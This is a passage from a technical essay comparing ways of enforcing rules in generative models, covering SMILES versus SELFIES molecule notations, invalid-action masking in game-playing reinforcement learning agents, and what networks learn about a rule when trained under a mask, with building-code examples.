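Molecule generators allow a closer comparison between guaranteeing a rule and discarding failures, because researchers can train the same kind of network on the same molecules and change only the notation. The main rule is valence, the number of bonds an atom can form: one for fluorine, two for oxygen, three for nitrogen and four for carbon. A generator can write molecules that break this rule in SMILES, a common notation, but not in SELFIES, an alternative.

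### Two ways to write a molecule

In SMILES, letters stand for atoms, "=" for a double bond and "#" for a triple bond. The notation omits single bonds and most hydrogen atoms. The string `FC=C=N` describes a chain of fluorine, carbon, carbon and nitrogen, joined by a single bond and then two double bonds. Parentheses enclose side branches, and a pair of matching digits closes a ring.

Most combinations of these symbols don't describe a possible molecule. *SELFIES and the future of molecular string representations* (Krenn, Ai and colleagues, 2022) gives two examples. `CC(CCCC` is meaningless because it opens a branch and never closes it. `CO=CC` has a meaning, but it gives the oxygen atom three bonds.

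*Self-Referencing Embedded Strings (SELFIES)* (Krenn, Häse and colleagues, 2020) introduced a notation that prevents both errors. A decoder program reads the string one symbol at a time and tracks how many bonds the latest atom can still form. If a symbol specifies more bonds than that, the decoder uses a weaker bond. The table shows how the decoder reads `[F][=C][=C][#N]`.

| Symbol | Bonds still available | What the decoder adds |
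|---|---|---|
| `[F]` | (start) | Fluorine |
| `[=C]` | 1 | Carbon, with a single bond instead of a double one |
| `[=C]` | 3 | Carbon, with a double bond |
| `[#N]` | 2 | Nitrogen, with a double bond instead of a triple one |

The result is the same molecule as before, `FC=C=N`. Taken literally, the four symbols would have given `F=C=C#N`, in which fluorine has two bonds and the second carbon has five. Branches are always valid too, because the symbol after a branch marker gives the branch's length, so no closing symbol is needed. The decoder adds a ring only if the atom at the other end has a bond to spare.

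Like a mask, the decoder enforces a rule that the generator doesn't need to have learned, but it reinterprets an invalid step instead of removing it. Suppose that after `[F]` the generator gives `[=C]` a probability of 0.5, `[C]` 0.2 and `[O]` 0.3. A mask would remove `[=C]` and rescale the rest, giving carbon 0.4 and oxygen 0.6. The decoder turns `[=C]` into a carbon with a single bond, so carbon gets 0.7 and oxygen stays at 0.3. The generator also continues from `[=C]`, although the decoded molecule has a single bond there. With a mask, it would continue from a partial molecule that satisfies the rule.

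### Skinnider's comparison

In *Invalid SMILES are beneficial rather than detrimental to chemical language models*, Skinnider (2024) tested whether guaranteed validity gives better molecules. He trained 180 small language models, half on SMILES and half on SELFIES versions of the same molecules. The main results come from models trained on ten random sets of 100,000 molecules from ChEMBL, a chemical database. He trained other models on more or less data, less varied molecules, several strings per molecule, or a different database. Others used the transformer architecture, the basis of today's large language models. Each trained model generated 500,000 strings.

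The main measure was the Fréchet ChemNet distance, which compares generated molecules with real ones through the activations of a neural network, ChemNet. Park, Song and Lee (2025), in *ChemFixer*, give the formula as

FCD = ‖μ_G − μ_R‖² + Tr(Σ_G + Σ_R − 2(Σ_G Σ_R)^½),

where μ is the average of the activations, Σ is their covariance, and G and R are the generated and real molecules. Lower is better, and zero means that the averages and covariances match. Skinnider left out copies of training molecules, so a model couldn't score well by memorising them.

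The SELFIES models produced valid molecules every time, and the SMILES models did so 90.2% of the time on average. But after Skinnider discarded the invalid strings, the SMILES models' molecules were significantly closer to the training set. This held for all the variations in data and architecture, and the advantage was greater for models that produced more invalid strings.

A possible explanation is that the invalid strings were poor samples to begin with. Skinnider tested this by comparing the losses of valid and invalid strings. The loss of a string x is −ln P(x), so a high loss means the model gave the string a low probability. *UnCorrupt SMILES* classifies errors into six types, including unclosed rings, unmatched parentheses and atoms with too many bonds. Invalid strings of all six types had higher losses than valid strings. This was partly because the invalid strings were longer,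 but their loss per character was also higher.

Software that predicts the ingredients for making a molecule shows a similar pattern. According to *ConfRetro*, one such program gave valid SMILES for 99.4% of its first choices, but validity fell to 74.9% for its top ten.

These comparisons don't show that discarding invalid strings caused the improvement, because SMILES and SELFIES differ in other ways. Skinnider therefore took strings that the SELFIES models had generated and decoded them again with looser limits on the number of bonds per atom. In the first version, which he calls "Texas SELFIES", carbon could have five bonds, and he discarded the strings that now gave impossible molecules. In the second version, he set every limit to 999, which in effect removed the rule from the decoder. The distance from the training set fell in the first version and further in the second.

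This is the strongest evidence in the study, because the generator and its strings stayed the same and only the treatment of invalid strings changed. Discarding the invalid strings removed much of the gap between the notations, though the SMILES models generally remained ahead. Skinnider describes the effect as robust to changes in the training data, but it may not be universal, because the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.17) for models trained on GDB-13, a database of small molecules.

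### How repair changes the molecules

The repaired molecules also differed in structure. The SELFIES models produced too few aromatic rings (unusually stable rings such as benzene) and too many aliphatic rings, which lack this stability. The strings that needed repair had the same imbalance, and discarding them reversed it. A likely cause is that SELFIES writes an aromatic ring with alternating single and double bonds, so a decoder that changes one double bond to a single bond can make the ring aliphatic.

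If Z is the share of strings that are valid without repair, the decoder's output is a mixture:

SELFIES output = Z × (molecules valid without repair) + (1 − Z) × (repaired molecules).

Suppose that an aromatic ring appears in 60% of the molecules from strings that need no repair and 30% of those from repaired strings. If 90% of strings need no repair, 57% of the whole output contains a ring. If only 60% need no repair, the share falls to 48%. Discarding the strings that need repair gives 60% in both cases. This explains why discarding helped more when a model made more mistakes.

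The bias also affected how well the models covered unfamiliar molecules. GDB-13 lists about 975 million drug-like molecules with up to 13 atoms, not counting hydrogen. Skinnider trained models on 100,000 of them and drew 100 million strings from each model. The SMILES models found a significantly larger share of the database. The SELFIES models produced more valid molecules, but many of these were not in it. But SMILES has its own bias. *Exploring the GDB-13 chemical space using deep generative models* reports that a SMILES model had more difficulty with molecules that contain many rings, partly because their strings are longer.

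Similarity to a training set measures quality only indirectly, but Skinnider also tested the models on a task with known correct answers: identifying a natural product from its mass alone. The system sampled 100 million strings, kept the molecules with a matching mass, and ranked them by how often they had appeared. The models that could generate invalid strings did significantly better on this task too.

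Discarding invalid strings also took little computation. Checking a million SMILES strings took an average of 7.5 minutes on one processor, or less than half a millisecond each. When 90.2% of strings are valid, the generator needs an average of 1.11 attempts to produce a valid molecule.

### Where guaranteed validity helps

An earlier comparison favoured SELFIES. In *Keeping it Simple*, Flam-Shepherd, Zhu and Aspuru-Guzik (2021) trained language models on three sets of molecules that they expected to be hard to learn. They concluded that SELFIES seemed to improve performance on every task. Aspuru-Guzik had helped to develop SELFIES.

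| Training molecules | Valid: SMILES / SELFIES | New among the valid, distinct molecules: SMILES / SELFIES |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to make and far more soluble in oil than in water | 94.1% / 100% | 72.1% / 87.1% |
| A mixture of four kinds | 96.9% / 100% | 93.7% / 95.0% |
| More than 100 atoms, not counting hydrogen | 87.6% / 100% | 99.9% / 99.9% |

The SELFIES model did as well or better on these measures. But for the first two tasks, Flam-Shepherd and colleagues also compared generated molecules with training molecules on six properties, such as weight and complexity, and the SMILES model's molecules were closer on all six. They suggest that the SMILES model may have memorised more of its training data, which would also explain why it produced fewer new molecules. On the very large molecules, the SELFIES model matched the training data more closely. A SMILES model has more chances to make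 an error in a long string, so guaranteed validity is more useful for large molecules.

They also tested two systems that build a molecule step by step as a network of atoms and enforce valence as they go, which is closer to masking. Both did worse overall than the language models on the first two tasks, and neither could learn the large molecules. The constraint may not be the cause, since these systems also have a different architecture.

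SELFIES has a clear advantage when a program changes strings at random, as in evolutionary search. In the paper that introduced SELFIES, Krenn and colleagues started from the SMILES string of one molecule and found that 9.9% of strings were still valid after one random change and 1.1%, or about one in 91, after three. With SELFIES, every changed string was valid. Random changes don't take a model's probabilities into account, so discarding the invalid strings loses many candidates without selecting the ones a model considers more probable.

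Repair can also help when every request needs an answer. In *How to Make Large Language Models Generate 100% Valid Molecules?*, Tao, Tang and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4, now an old model, to produce molecules from written descriptions. With SELFIES, all its answers were valid and 17.9% were exactly right. With SMILES, 89.9% were valid and 28.0% were exactly right. Tao and colleagues think SMILES produced more exact matches partly because it is far more common in language models' training data.

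Their own method, SmiSelf, combines SMILES and SELFIES. The model writes SMILES, and a program repairs only the invalid strings, for instance by skipping a surplus closing parenthesis and then applying the SELFIES rules. They report that every answer is then valid and that the other scores stay the same or improve. This is compatible with Skinnider's findings, because he could discard 10% of a huge sample and still have plenty of molecules, but a user who gets only one answer to a description has nothing left if that answer is invalid.

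How invalid predictions are counted also matters for DeepSMILES, a notation that prevents most errors with parentheses and rings but doesn't enforce valence. In *Transformer-based molecular fragment prediction using SMILES and DeepSMILES representations*, 54.2% of predictions were valid with DeepSMILES and 43.5% with SMILES. The valid predictions were about equally similar to the right answers, averaging 0.66 with DeepSMILES and 0.67 with SMILES on a scale where 1 is the highest. If invalid predictions count as zero, DeepSMILES leads with an average of about 0.36, compared with 0.29 for SMILES.

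Park and colleagues developed ChemFixer, a language model trained to repair invalid SMILES. When they tested it on six generators, the repaired molecules were further from real ones than the molecules that had been valid from the start. This agrees with Skinnider's results, but the difference was small. For one generator, the distances were 0.299 and 0.266. For a generator trained on only about 2,000 drug molecules, ChemFixer raised validity from about 55% to 87%. Park and colleagues argue that repair recovers promising drug candidates that filtering would lose. Their evidence so far comes only from computer predictions, including simulations in which two repaired molecules bound to proteins.

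### From valence to building codes

Designers could create a similar notation for some building rules. In the restaurant with a limit of 300 m², the compulsory rooms need at least 260 m², which leaves 40 m² to share out. The generator could write a number from 0 to 1 for each room, and a decoder could add that share of the remaining spare area to the room's minimum. If the generator wrote 0.75 for the dining room, the decoder would draw 150 + 0.75 × 40 = 180 m². A value of 0.5 for the kitchen would then mean 60 + 0.5 × 10 = 65 m². No string could produce a plan over the limit, but the same number would mean different areas in different places, which might make the notation harder to learn. A notation for escape distances would be much harder to find, because they depend on the whole plan, whereas valence mostly depends on one atom at a time.

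Skinnider's results are a reason for caution about repaired buildings, but they don't directly measure the effect of a mask. A mask would change the mixture of designs differently, through the step-by-step rescaling described earlier.

Discarding illegal buildings would probably also fail to improve the quality of the rest. Discarding invalid molecules worked because the models had trained only on valid ones and had learned most of the rules, so an invalid string usually meant that something had gone wrong. A generator that has never learned the fire code can break it in an otherwise excellent design. In the invented example below, 10% of a generator's designs are badly planned.

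| What the generator has learned | Good designs that break the rule | Bad designs that break the rule | Bad designs among those left after discarding |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rule | 2% | 50% | 5% |
| Nothing related to the rule | 50% | 50% | 10% |
| Habits that conflict with the rule | 80% | 50% | 22% |

Discarding illegal designs halves the share of bad designs in the first row, leaves it unchanged in the second, and more than doubles it in the third. The third row could describe a generator that learned from well-planned buildings in a country where exit doors normally open inwards.

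Developers could tell which case they are in by comparing the generator's losses on legal and illegal buildings, as Skinnider did for valid and invalid SMILES strings. If the illegal buildings have much higher losses, discarding them probably removes poor designs as well. But a large difference could also mean that the generator has learned something about the rule, which is a problem if it was not supposed to.

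## Agents trained under a mask, before and after it is removed

To test whether a generator has learned a rule, researchers can train it under a mask, remove the mask and count the violations. This is more direct than comparing its losses on legal and illegal designs. They have run the mask test on game-playing agents, which choose one action at a time and learn by reinforcement, becoming more likely to repeat actions that lead to better rewards than expected. Games suit the test because the software can always work out which actions are legal, and most actions are usually illegal.

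### Four ways to handle illegal actions

*A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Huang and Ontañón, 2020) uses μRTS, a minimal strategy game on a square grid. The agent controls a base and a worker that starts near a mine. The agent scores a point when the worker collects a resource and another when the worker delivers it to the base. An episode lasts at most 200 steps.

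At each step, the agent picks the square of the unit that should act, then the type of action and its details. Usually only the squares of the base and the worker are legal. A random choice of square is then legal one time in 8 on a 4×4 map and one time in 288 on a 24×24 map.

Huang and Ontañón compared four arrangements:

- **Penalty.** The agent can choose any square and loses a fixed amount for each illegal action. They tried 0, 0.01, 0.1 and 1 point.
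- **Mask.** The agent can only choose squares with a unit it can command, both in training and in the test.
- **Mask with unmasked gradients.** The mask restricts the agent's choices, but the training updates use the probabilities from before masking.
- **Mask removed.** The agent trains under the ordinary mask and takes the test without it.

The mask covered which unit acts and which target it attacks, but not details such as the direction of a move. The table shows average scores over four training runs, using the best of the four penalties for each map.

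| Map | Best penalty | Mask | Mask with unmasked gradients | Mask removed | Invalid units selected per episode, mask removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4×4 | 40.0 | 40.0 | 59.6 | 33.5 | 64 |
| 10×10 | 0.5 | 40.0 | 40.0 | 25.9 | 129 |
| 16×16 | 1.0 | 40.0 | 40.0 | 17.3 | 165 |
| 24×24 | 0.5 | 40.0 | 38.5 | 17.4 | 150 |

The agents trained with the mask scored 40 on every map and found their first reward within 0.1% of the training time. Those that lost points for illegal actions instead scored almost nothing on the three larger maps. Most of them had learned to avoid illegal actions but not to collect resources. A penalty of a full point seems to have discouraged agents from trying anything, since the agents given that penalty scored zero even on the smallest map.

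Once the mask was removed, the agents selected an invalid unit in more than four-fifths of their steps on the 16×16 map. On the 24×24 map, they selected a valid unit in about 49 of 200 steps, but this was still roughly 70 times as often as a random player would. Huang and Ontañón conclude that agents trained under a mask can still behave usefully, to some extent, without it.

### Why a masked step sends no signal to the forbidden action

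Choosing legal squares more often than chance doesn't prove that the agents had learned which squares were legal. Huang and Ontañón give a small example that shows how the training update works. An agent has four possible actions, each with a score of 1 and therefore a probability of 0.25. It chooses one and receives a reward of 1. The update to the score of action *i* is then proportional to

(1 if *i* is the chosen action, otherwise 0) − (probability of *i*).

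Now suppose that a mask forbids one of the four actions by replacing its score with a large negative constant.

| Action | Probability, no mask | Update, no mask | Probability, mask | Update, mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal and chosen | 0.25 | +0.75 | 0.33 | +0.67 |
| Legal, not chosen (two actions) | 0.25 each | −0.25 each | 0.33 each | −0.33 each |
| Forbidden | 0.25 | −0.25 | 0 | 0 |

The mask replaces a forbidden action's score with a constant, so changing the original score has no effect and the action's update is zero. Huang and Ontañón prove that this is still a correct update for improving the masked agent, but it carries no information about the forbidden action.

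Adding the masked updates to the original scores and then switching off the mask gives the forbidden action a probability of 23% and the two legal actions that the agent didn't choose 16% each. The forbidden action is now more likely than these two because the reward lowered their scores but didn't change the forbidden action's score.

The same arithmetic can explain why removing the mask did more damage on larger maps. Suppose that training has raised the score of the worker's square by 5 and left the forbidden squares where they started. Ignoring the base, the probability of choosing the worker without a mask is

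e⁵ / (e⁵ + number of forbidden squares),

which is 91% with the 14 forbidden squares of a 4×4 map and 21% with the 574 of a 24×24 map. This agent would beat chance easily on both maps, although it has only learned that moving the worker pays. In a real network, all the scores depend on shared weights, so the scores of forbidden squares can also drift.

### When the update includes the forbidden actions

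Updates based on the unmasked probabilities do change the forbidden action's score. In the example, it would fall by 0.25, as it does without a mask. Huang and Ontañón warned that these updates changed the agent's behaviour abruptly. On the largest map, agents trained this way took 49% of the training time to reach a score of 40, compared with 18% for agents trained with the ordinary mask. Huang and Ontañón tested these agents only with the mask on, so the experiment doesn't show whether the agents had learned the rule.

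Hou, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the Use of Invalid Action Masking in Reinforcement Learning*, ran the missing test on the same four maps, training agents for twice as long. Once the mask was removed, agents from ordinary masked training scored a little on the 4×4 map and nothing on the other three. Agents trained with the unmasked gradients still scored about 30.

Hou and colleagues also worked out what separates the two updates. If *s* is again the total probability of the allowed actions, the masked probability of a legal action is its original probability divided by *s*. Taking logarithms and then gradients gives

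unmasked gradient = masked gradient + *A* × gradient of ln *s*,

where *A* is the advantage, a measure of how much better the action turned out than the agent expected. When *A* is positive, the extra term moves probability from forbidden actions to allowed ones. The formula also implies that a disappointing legal action has the opposite effect and makes the forbidden ones more likely. The agents evidently learned much of the rule anyway.

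The best results without a mask came from a third update, which adjusts for the difference between the masked and unmasked probabilities and improves the unmasked agent directly. All three methods let the agent take only legal actions, but what it learned about illegal ones depended on the update.

*MuZero*, a system that plans ahead in board games, learned the rules from legal play. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019) reports that MuZero masks illegal moves only at the current position. It uses no mask for the later positions in its search, because its network quickly learns not to predict moves that never occur in its training games. The network is trained to predict the results of its own search over all possible moves, so predicting an illegal move counts as an error. The ordinary training loss for language models also penalises probability on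 tokens that never appear.

Hou and colleagues' results also weaken the case against penalties. With the longer training, a penalty of 0.01 gave scores above 30 on the 10×10 map, where Huang and Ontañón's agents had scored almost nothing, but it still failed on the two larger maps. Agents still learned the task fastest with the ordinary mask, although their final scores averaged only about 34, while the other two masked methods reached nearly 40. *Gym-μRTS* (2021), a follow-up that covers the full game, describes masking as the most important augmentation in its experiments.

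### How training without a mask suppresses legal actions

Penalties can also teach an agent to avoid an action even where it is legal. Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues (2026) prove in *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms* that this happens under fairly general conditions.

Suppose that an action is illegal in every situation the agent has met so far, but legal in a situation *s*\* that it hasn't reached. The proof has three steps:

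1. In the situations the agent has met, the illegal action does worse than the best legal one, so training lowers its score.
2. The network uses the same weights in every situation. If its internal features at *s*\* overlap with those of the earlier situations, the action's score falls at *s*\* too.
3. The updates to the scores of all *n* actions add up to zero, so a fall in one score means that the others rise on average. The denominator of the softmax therefore can't drop below its starting value.

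If the action's score at *s*\* has fallen by a total of *K*, and all actions started out equally likely, its probability there is at most

e^(−*K*) / *n*.

With 43 actions, the starting probability is 0.023, and a fall of 5.5 brings it below 0.0001. The updates get smaller as the action becomes rarer in the situations the agent visits, so the decline slows. The proof also assumes that the network's features stay fixed, but they change during training.

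Zabounidis and colleagues tested the prediction in Craftax, a survival game in which the player gathers materials, makes tools and explores nine floors. Usually only five to eight of its 43 actions are legal. The player can descend to the next floor only after killing eight monsters on the current one, and only while standing on a ladder.

Without a mask, the agent's probability of descending when it was legal fell from 0.023 to below 0.0001 in the first 50 million of a billion training frames, and it stayed below 0.01 for more than 100 million frames. With a mask, the probability stayed between about 0.5 and 1. In a simpler game, again without a mask, the probability of opening a door next to the agent fell from 0.09 to below 0.001.

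Illegal actions in Craftax do nothing and carry no penalty, so a wasted step is enough to cause the suppression. An extra reward for keeping the choice of actions varied, a common remedy, doesn't prevent it. Zabounidis and colleagues show that this reward counteracts suppression only once the agent has reached the situation and the action has already become rare.

The damage wasn't permanent, because the unmasked agent eventually reached enough ladders to learn what they were for. Its final score was 43.9, close to the masked agent's 45.6.

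Something similar could happen with the Hong Kong rule on exit doors. A generator trained on large restaurants, with a penalty for every inward-opening door, might stop proposing such doors for 20-seat cafés, where they are legal. A mask avoids this because it never pushes the door's score down.

### Teaching the agent what the mask contains

The same lack of pressure means that masked training does little to teach the agent to distinguish situations where an action is legal from those where it is not. Zabounidis and colleagues compared the network's activations in the two kinds of situation and found a correlation of about 0.8 or higher after ordinary masked training.

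This measure has a weakness, since two sets of activations can be highly correlated and still differ in a detail that indicates whether the action is legal. A probe trained on the masked agent's activations would be a better test. The agent's behaviour is stronger evidence. During the first 200 million frames, it gave descending a probability of about 0.3 to 0.5 when descending was illegal, up from 0.023 at the start.

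This is the reverse of suppression. The agent earned rewards for descending wherever the mask allowed it, so the score for descending rose. Because the weights are shared, the score also rose in similar situations where descending was forbidden, and the mask prevented any correction.

Zabounidis and colleagues then gave the network an extra task. For each action, an additional output predicts whether the action is legal, and the mask supplies the right answer. The training loss becomes

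total loss = reinforcement learning loss + λ × prediction loss,

where λ sets the weight of the extra task. In the better of two versions, a mistake counts for more if it would change what the agent does. The correlation fell to about 0.4, and the predictions were 99% accurate. The agent could then use its own predictions as a mask.

The table gives scores in Craftax for the network with the best results.

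| Training | Score with the true mask | Score with predicted legality |
|---|---|---|
| Mask only | 45.6 | −0.9 |
| Mask and prediction, all actions weighted equally | 45.0 | 21.2 |
| Mask and prediction, weighted by effect on behaviour | 48.8 | 43.2 |

The best agent scored close to 43.9, the score of the agent trained without a mask, when it used its own predictions in place of the true mask. This was more than five points below its score with the true mask.

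The −0.9 for ordinary masked training is equivalent to losing nine health points and achieving nothing, since the game takes away 0.1 for each health point lost. An illegal action leaves the player standing still, so the agent may well have repeated the same illegal action until it died. In the simpler door game, scores fell from 0.9–1.0 to 0.1–0.3.

These figures may exaggerate the agent's ignorance, however. Zabounidis and colleagues describe them as results with the true mask removed, but list them under predicted masks and attribute them partly to the lack of a trained predictor. If they used an untrained predictor as the mask, it would have blocked legal actions at random, and even an agent that knew the rule would have failed. The μRTS results don't have this ambiguity and also show a large drop.

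Together, the experiments suggest that an agent learns only a little about the rule from ordinary masked training. Some of this apparent knowledge is probably just a preference for actions that earned rewards.

A small addition to the training is enough to change this. Even with λ at 0.1, a hundredth of the usual setting, the predictions were about 97% accurate. Always answering "illegal" would be right 81 to 88% of the time, so the network had learned a good deal. Accuracy was the same whether or not the agent also trained under the mask, so the knowledge came from the labels.

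A developer who wants a generator that does not know the rule therefore has to keep the mask out of both the training loss and the generator's inputs, where the chip-placement networks received it. Adding the prediction task looks like a harmless improvement because it raised the score under the true mask from 45.6 to 48.8 in the best network, although it brought no gain in the other two that Zabounidis and colleagues tried. As long as the mask stayed on, not knowing the rule did little harm to the agents' scores.

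### Capacity limits in a computer network

In *Diagnosing Constraint Awareness for Trustworthy Reinforcement Learning in MEC*, Sayegh, Al Housseini and colleagues studied a more practical rule. Their agents assign computing tasks from passing vehicles to roadside servers, and a server may take a task only if it has enough free processing power, memory and storage. One agent trained under a mask, and an otherwise identical one instead received a penalty for choosing an unsuitable server.

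The masked agent learned faster than the penalised agent and earned a reward of about 280, compared with 240 to 250. The penalised agent broke the rule in up to 65% of its early choices, but this fell to about 3% by the end.

Sayegh and colleagues used SHAP, a method that divides the credit for a decision among the inputs, to see what the agents had learned. Inputs that determine whether a server is suitable, such as its free memory, received 52% of the credit in the masked agent and 60% in the penalised one. The masked agent was also less stable when the servers lost capacity or demand rose.

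The gap of eight percentage points is modest, and the masked agent still relied heavily on the relevant inputs. It may have used them for other purposes, since a server's free capacity also gives some indication of how busy it is. A generator can therefore use the inputs a rule depends on without having learned the rule.

### Why regulations may be different

Most game rules describe what is possible. A player who tries to command an empty square, for example, achieves nothing. An agent can learn such a rule without a penalty because the illegal action never earns a reward. But a design program can draw an exit door that breaks the fire code by opening inward, and the restaurant will score just as well on the usual measures. A generator without a mask would learn nothing about the fire code from such rewards.

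Regulations also often forbid things a designer would otherwise prefer, such as leaving out a second exit to save space. This could make a generator more likely to break a rule once the mask is removed than if it chose at random. Suppose a door must be at least 800 mm wide and the reward favours narrow doors because they leave more room for tables. In the invented example below, the generator has learned to add 1 to a door's score for every 100 mm of width saved, and it scores doors under 800 mm the same way, although the mask has always blocked them.

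| Door width | Probability with the mask | Probability without the mask |
|---|---|---|
| 700 mm (illegal) | 0 | 64% |
| 800 mm | 67% | 24% |
| 900 mm | 24% | 9% |
| 1,000 mm | 9% | 3% |

The generator breaks the rule 64% of the time, while a random choice among the four doors would break it only 25% of the time. The masked agent that tried to descend without a ladder may have made the same kind of mistake. In such cases, a low unmasked validity rate reflects what the reward favours as well as what the generator hasn't learned.

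Other differences make regulations harder to learn. The legality of a game action usually depends on the current situation, which the agent can see, but a building rule may depend on a room the generator hasn't drawn yet. An exact mask may also block a step because of a dead end many steps later. Even with the mask's answers as labels, whether a step is allowed would probably be harder for a small additional output to predict than whether the player is standing on a ladder.

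The agents in these experiments also had no knowledge of the rules before training. But a language model that designs buildings may already have been trained on the fire code. Masked updates would not reliably remove that knowledge, because they do not directly raise or lower the scores of forbidden steps.

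## Training a generator on masked outputs: when the rule enters the weights

Most generators learn by imitating examples rather than from rewards. A developer might collect the designs that a generator produced under a mask and train it further on the best ones, or use them to train a smaller generator. These designs contain no statement of the rule and no violations of it. Ordinary training on them still teaches the generator to avoid forbidden steps, because at each point the training lowers the scores of the options that the example didn't take.

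### Two parts of the training loss

A language model learns from an example one token at a time. At each position the loss is −ln p(t), where t is the next token in the example and p(t) is the probability that the model gave it. Kim splits this loss in two. If S is the set of tokens that the mask allows and p(S) is their total probability, then

−ln p(t) = −ln p(S) − ln (p(t) / p(S)).

The term −ln p(S) is the support loss. It is zero when all the probability is on allowed tokens and grows as more goes to forbidden ones. The other term, the masked loss, is the loss after masking and rescaling. It depends only on how the model divides its probability among the allowed tokens. The loss splits this way for any example that obeys the rule.

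In Kim's example, a model gives the tokens x, y and z probabilities of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4. The mask allows x and y, and the target token is x. The ordinary loss is −ln 0.3 = 1.204, the sum of a support loss of −ln 0.6 = 0.511 and a masked loss of −ln 0.5 = 0.693. If the probabilities change to 0.45, 0.45 and 0.1, the support loss falls to 0.105 while the masked loss stays at 0.693.

The gradients for the tokens' scores split in the same way. Training moves each score in the opposite direction to its gradient.

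| Token | Gradient of the support loss | Gradient of the masked loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| x (allowed, in the example) | −0.2 | −0.5 | −0.7 |
| y (allowed) | −0.2 | +0.5 | +0.3 |
| z (forbidden) | +0.4 | 0 | +0.4 |

The support loss alone lowers the score of z. This happens even if the training program has no access to the mask, because the ordinary loss always includes the support loss. To leave it out, and so keep the rule out of the weights, a developer has to run the mask at every position of every training example and rescale the probabilities before computing the loss.

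### When a generator trains on its own masked outputs

Kim's gradients simplify when a generator learns from its own masked designs. The examples then follow the masked distribution, so the gradient of the masked loss averages to zero. This leaves the gradient of the support loss, which for each option is the option's probability before masking minus its probability after. The averages for the restaurant's exit door are as follows.

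| Exit door | Before masking | After masking | Average gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opens inward only | 0.50 | 0 | +0.50 |
| Opens outward only | 0.30 | 0.75 | −0.45 |
| Swings both ways, with view panel | 0.10 | 0.25 | −0.15 |
| Swings both ways, no view panel | 0.10 | 0 | +0.10 |

On average, the first round of this training teaches the generator only the rule. If the developer keeps only the best designs, the generator also learns something about quality, but the training still discourages forbidden doors.

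For the game-playing agents, the extra term in Hou and colleagues' unmasked updates reduces the support loss after a good outcome but increases it after a disappointing one. In imitation, every example counts as a success, so the pressure is always to reduce the support loss.

### How much of a rule ordinary training teaches

A language model that recommends products for an online shop sometimes invents a title or names one that the shop doesn't stock. Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Eliminating Out-of-Domain Recommendations in LLM-based Recommender Systems*, trained Llama 3 8B on customers' histories with the ordinary loss, then asked it for ten recommendations without a mask. The table gives the share of recommendations that were not in the catalogue.

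| Catalogue | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Video games | 15.3% | 1.8% |
| Films and television | 52.5% | 17.5% |
| Toys | 91.0% | 35.9% |

The model clearly learned a good deal about what each catalogue contains, but the figures somewhat overstate how much, because it can easily stay within the catalogue by repeating a title that exists. After training, 39% of film recommendations and 35% of toy recommendations were duplicates, compared with 2 to 3% before.

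In the earlier *BenchCLAMP*, Roy, Thomson and colleagues (2022) trained five models to turn sentences into formal representations such as database queries. Each model was trained on 500 examples, 5,000 examples or a full training set, and tested with and without a grammar mask. The mask raised scores by an average of 2.7 points after training on 500 examples and by less than 1 point after training on the full sets. On one set of dialogue requests, it raised the score of the largest model, T5-3B, from 43.5% to 48.7% after training on 500 examples, but only from 82.6% to 83.0% after training on the full set. Roy and colleagues conclude that the full data is nearly enough for a model to learn the constraints.

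That conclusion is plausible, but their scores measure whether answers are correct, not whether they are legal. Their grammars also excluded some correct answers, up to 3.7% of them in one test set. A mask that blocks correct answers does more harm as a model improves, because the model proposes more of those answers. On one task, the fully trained T5-3B scored 86.3% without the mask and 85.6% with it. The shrinking benefit therefore overstates how much the models had learned about the rules.

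When the task was to analyse a sentence's grammar, the output had to account for every word, and even the trained models often failed to do this without a mask. A building generator might similarly learn from examples which doors to use well before it learns to include every compulsory room.

### Leaving out the support loss

Kim proposes training on the masked loss alone for efficiency, because a model that will always run under a mask wastes capacity by learning rules the mask already enforces. Kim proves that minimising the masked loss fits the masked distribution to the training data as closely as the model allows.

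This also addresses the distortion that made awkward restaurants so common. If the training set consists of good legal restaurants and 9% of them have the kitchen across the back, a generator that fits the data perfectly will choose that layout 9% of the time under the mask. Training the generator on its own masked outputs would not help, because they already contain the distortion.

Three theorems describe how a mask can reduce what a model needs. The simplest concerns width, the number of values the network passes to its final layer, which computes the token scores. Suppose a program has five variable names, and any two of them may be in scope (available for use) at a given point. With a mask, a single value *h* is enough. If the names have fixed weights of 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, and each name's score is its weight times *h*, then for any two names and any desired ratio between their probabilities,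 some *h* produces that ratio. The mask removes the other three names.

Without a mask, the two names in scope must also score higher than the other three. Changing *h* can only keep the names in order, reverse them or make them all equal, so it can't put the second and fourth names above the third. This model needs a width of at least 4. In general, if up to *m* tokens are legal at a time and they can be any *m* from a pool of at least 2*m* + 1, the minimum widths are

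- with the masked loss: *m* − 1
- with the ordinary loss: 2*m*.

Kim tested this on an artificial language with 61 variable names, 12 of them in scope at a time. For this language, the theorem gives minimum widths of 11 and 24. Small four-layer networks had to choose a name in scope according to preferences that depended on a function. The table gives the excess loss, the loss above the lowest any model could achieve.

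| Width | Trained on the masked loss | Trained on the ordinary loss |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.0004 | 1.07 |
| 32 | about 0.0005 | 0.18 |
| 64 | 0.0005 | 0.054 |

With the masked loss, the error fell from 0.01 at a width of 10 to 0.0004 at 11, which matches the threshold in the theorem. The models trained with the ordinary loss had a harder task because their figures include the support loss. But even when the mask was applied at test time, the ordinary model of width 64 had an excess of 0.027, about 50 times that of the masked-loss model of the same width.

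About half of the ordinary model's excess loss at that width was support loss, which implies that it put at least 97% of its probability, on average, on names in scope. A uniform distribution would have put 20% there. The model had learned the rule well, but doing so made it worse at learning the preferences it was also supposed to learn.

The saving depends on the legal options changing between situations. When Kim kept the same 12 names in scope throughout, both kinds of model reached an excess of about 0.0002 at a width of 12. By the same logic, withholding a fixed list of approved insulation materials would save a building generator almost nothing, while withholding rules whose legal options depend on the building's size, use and layout could save it much more.

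### A rule that takes many layers to compute

The theorem on depth concerns rules that a network needs several layers to work out. In Kim's second artificial language, 20 names form five groups of four, and an arithmetic formula determines which group is legal. For example, (2 + 4) × 3 is 18, which leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 5, so only x13 to x16 are allowed. A separate tag sets the preferences among the four names, such as 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, whichever group is legal.

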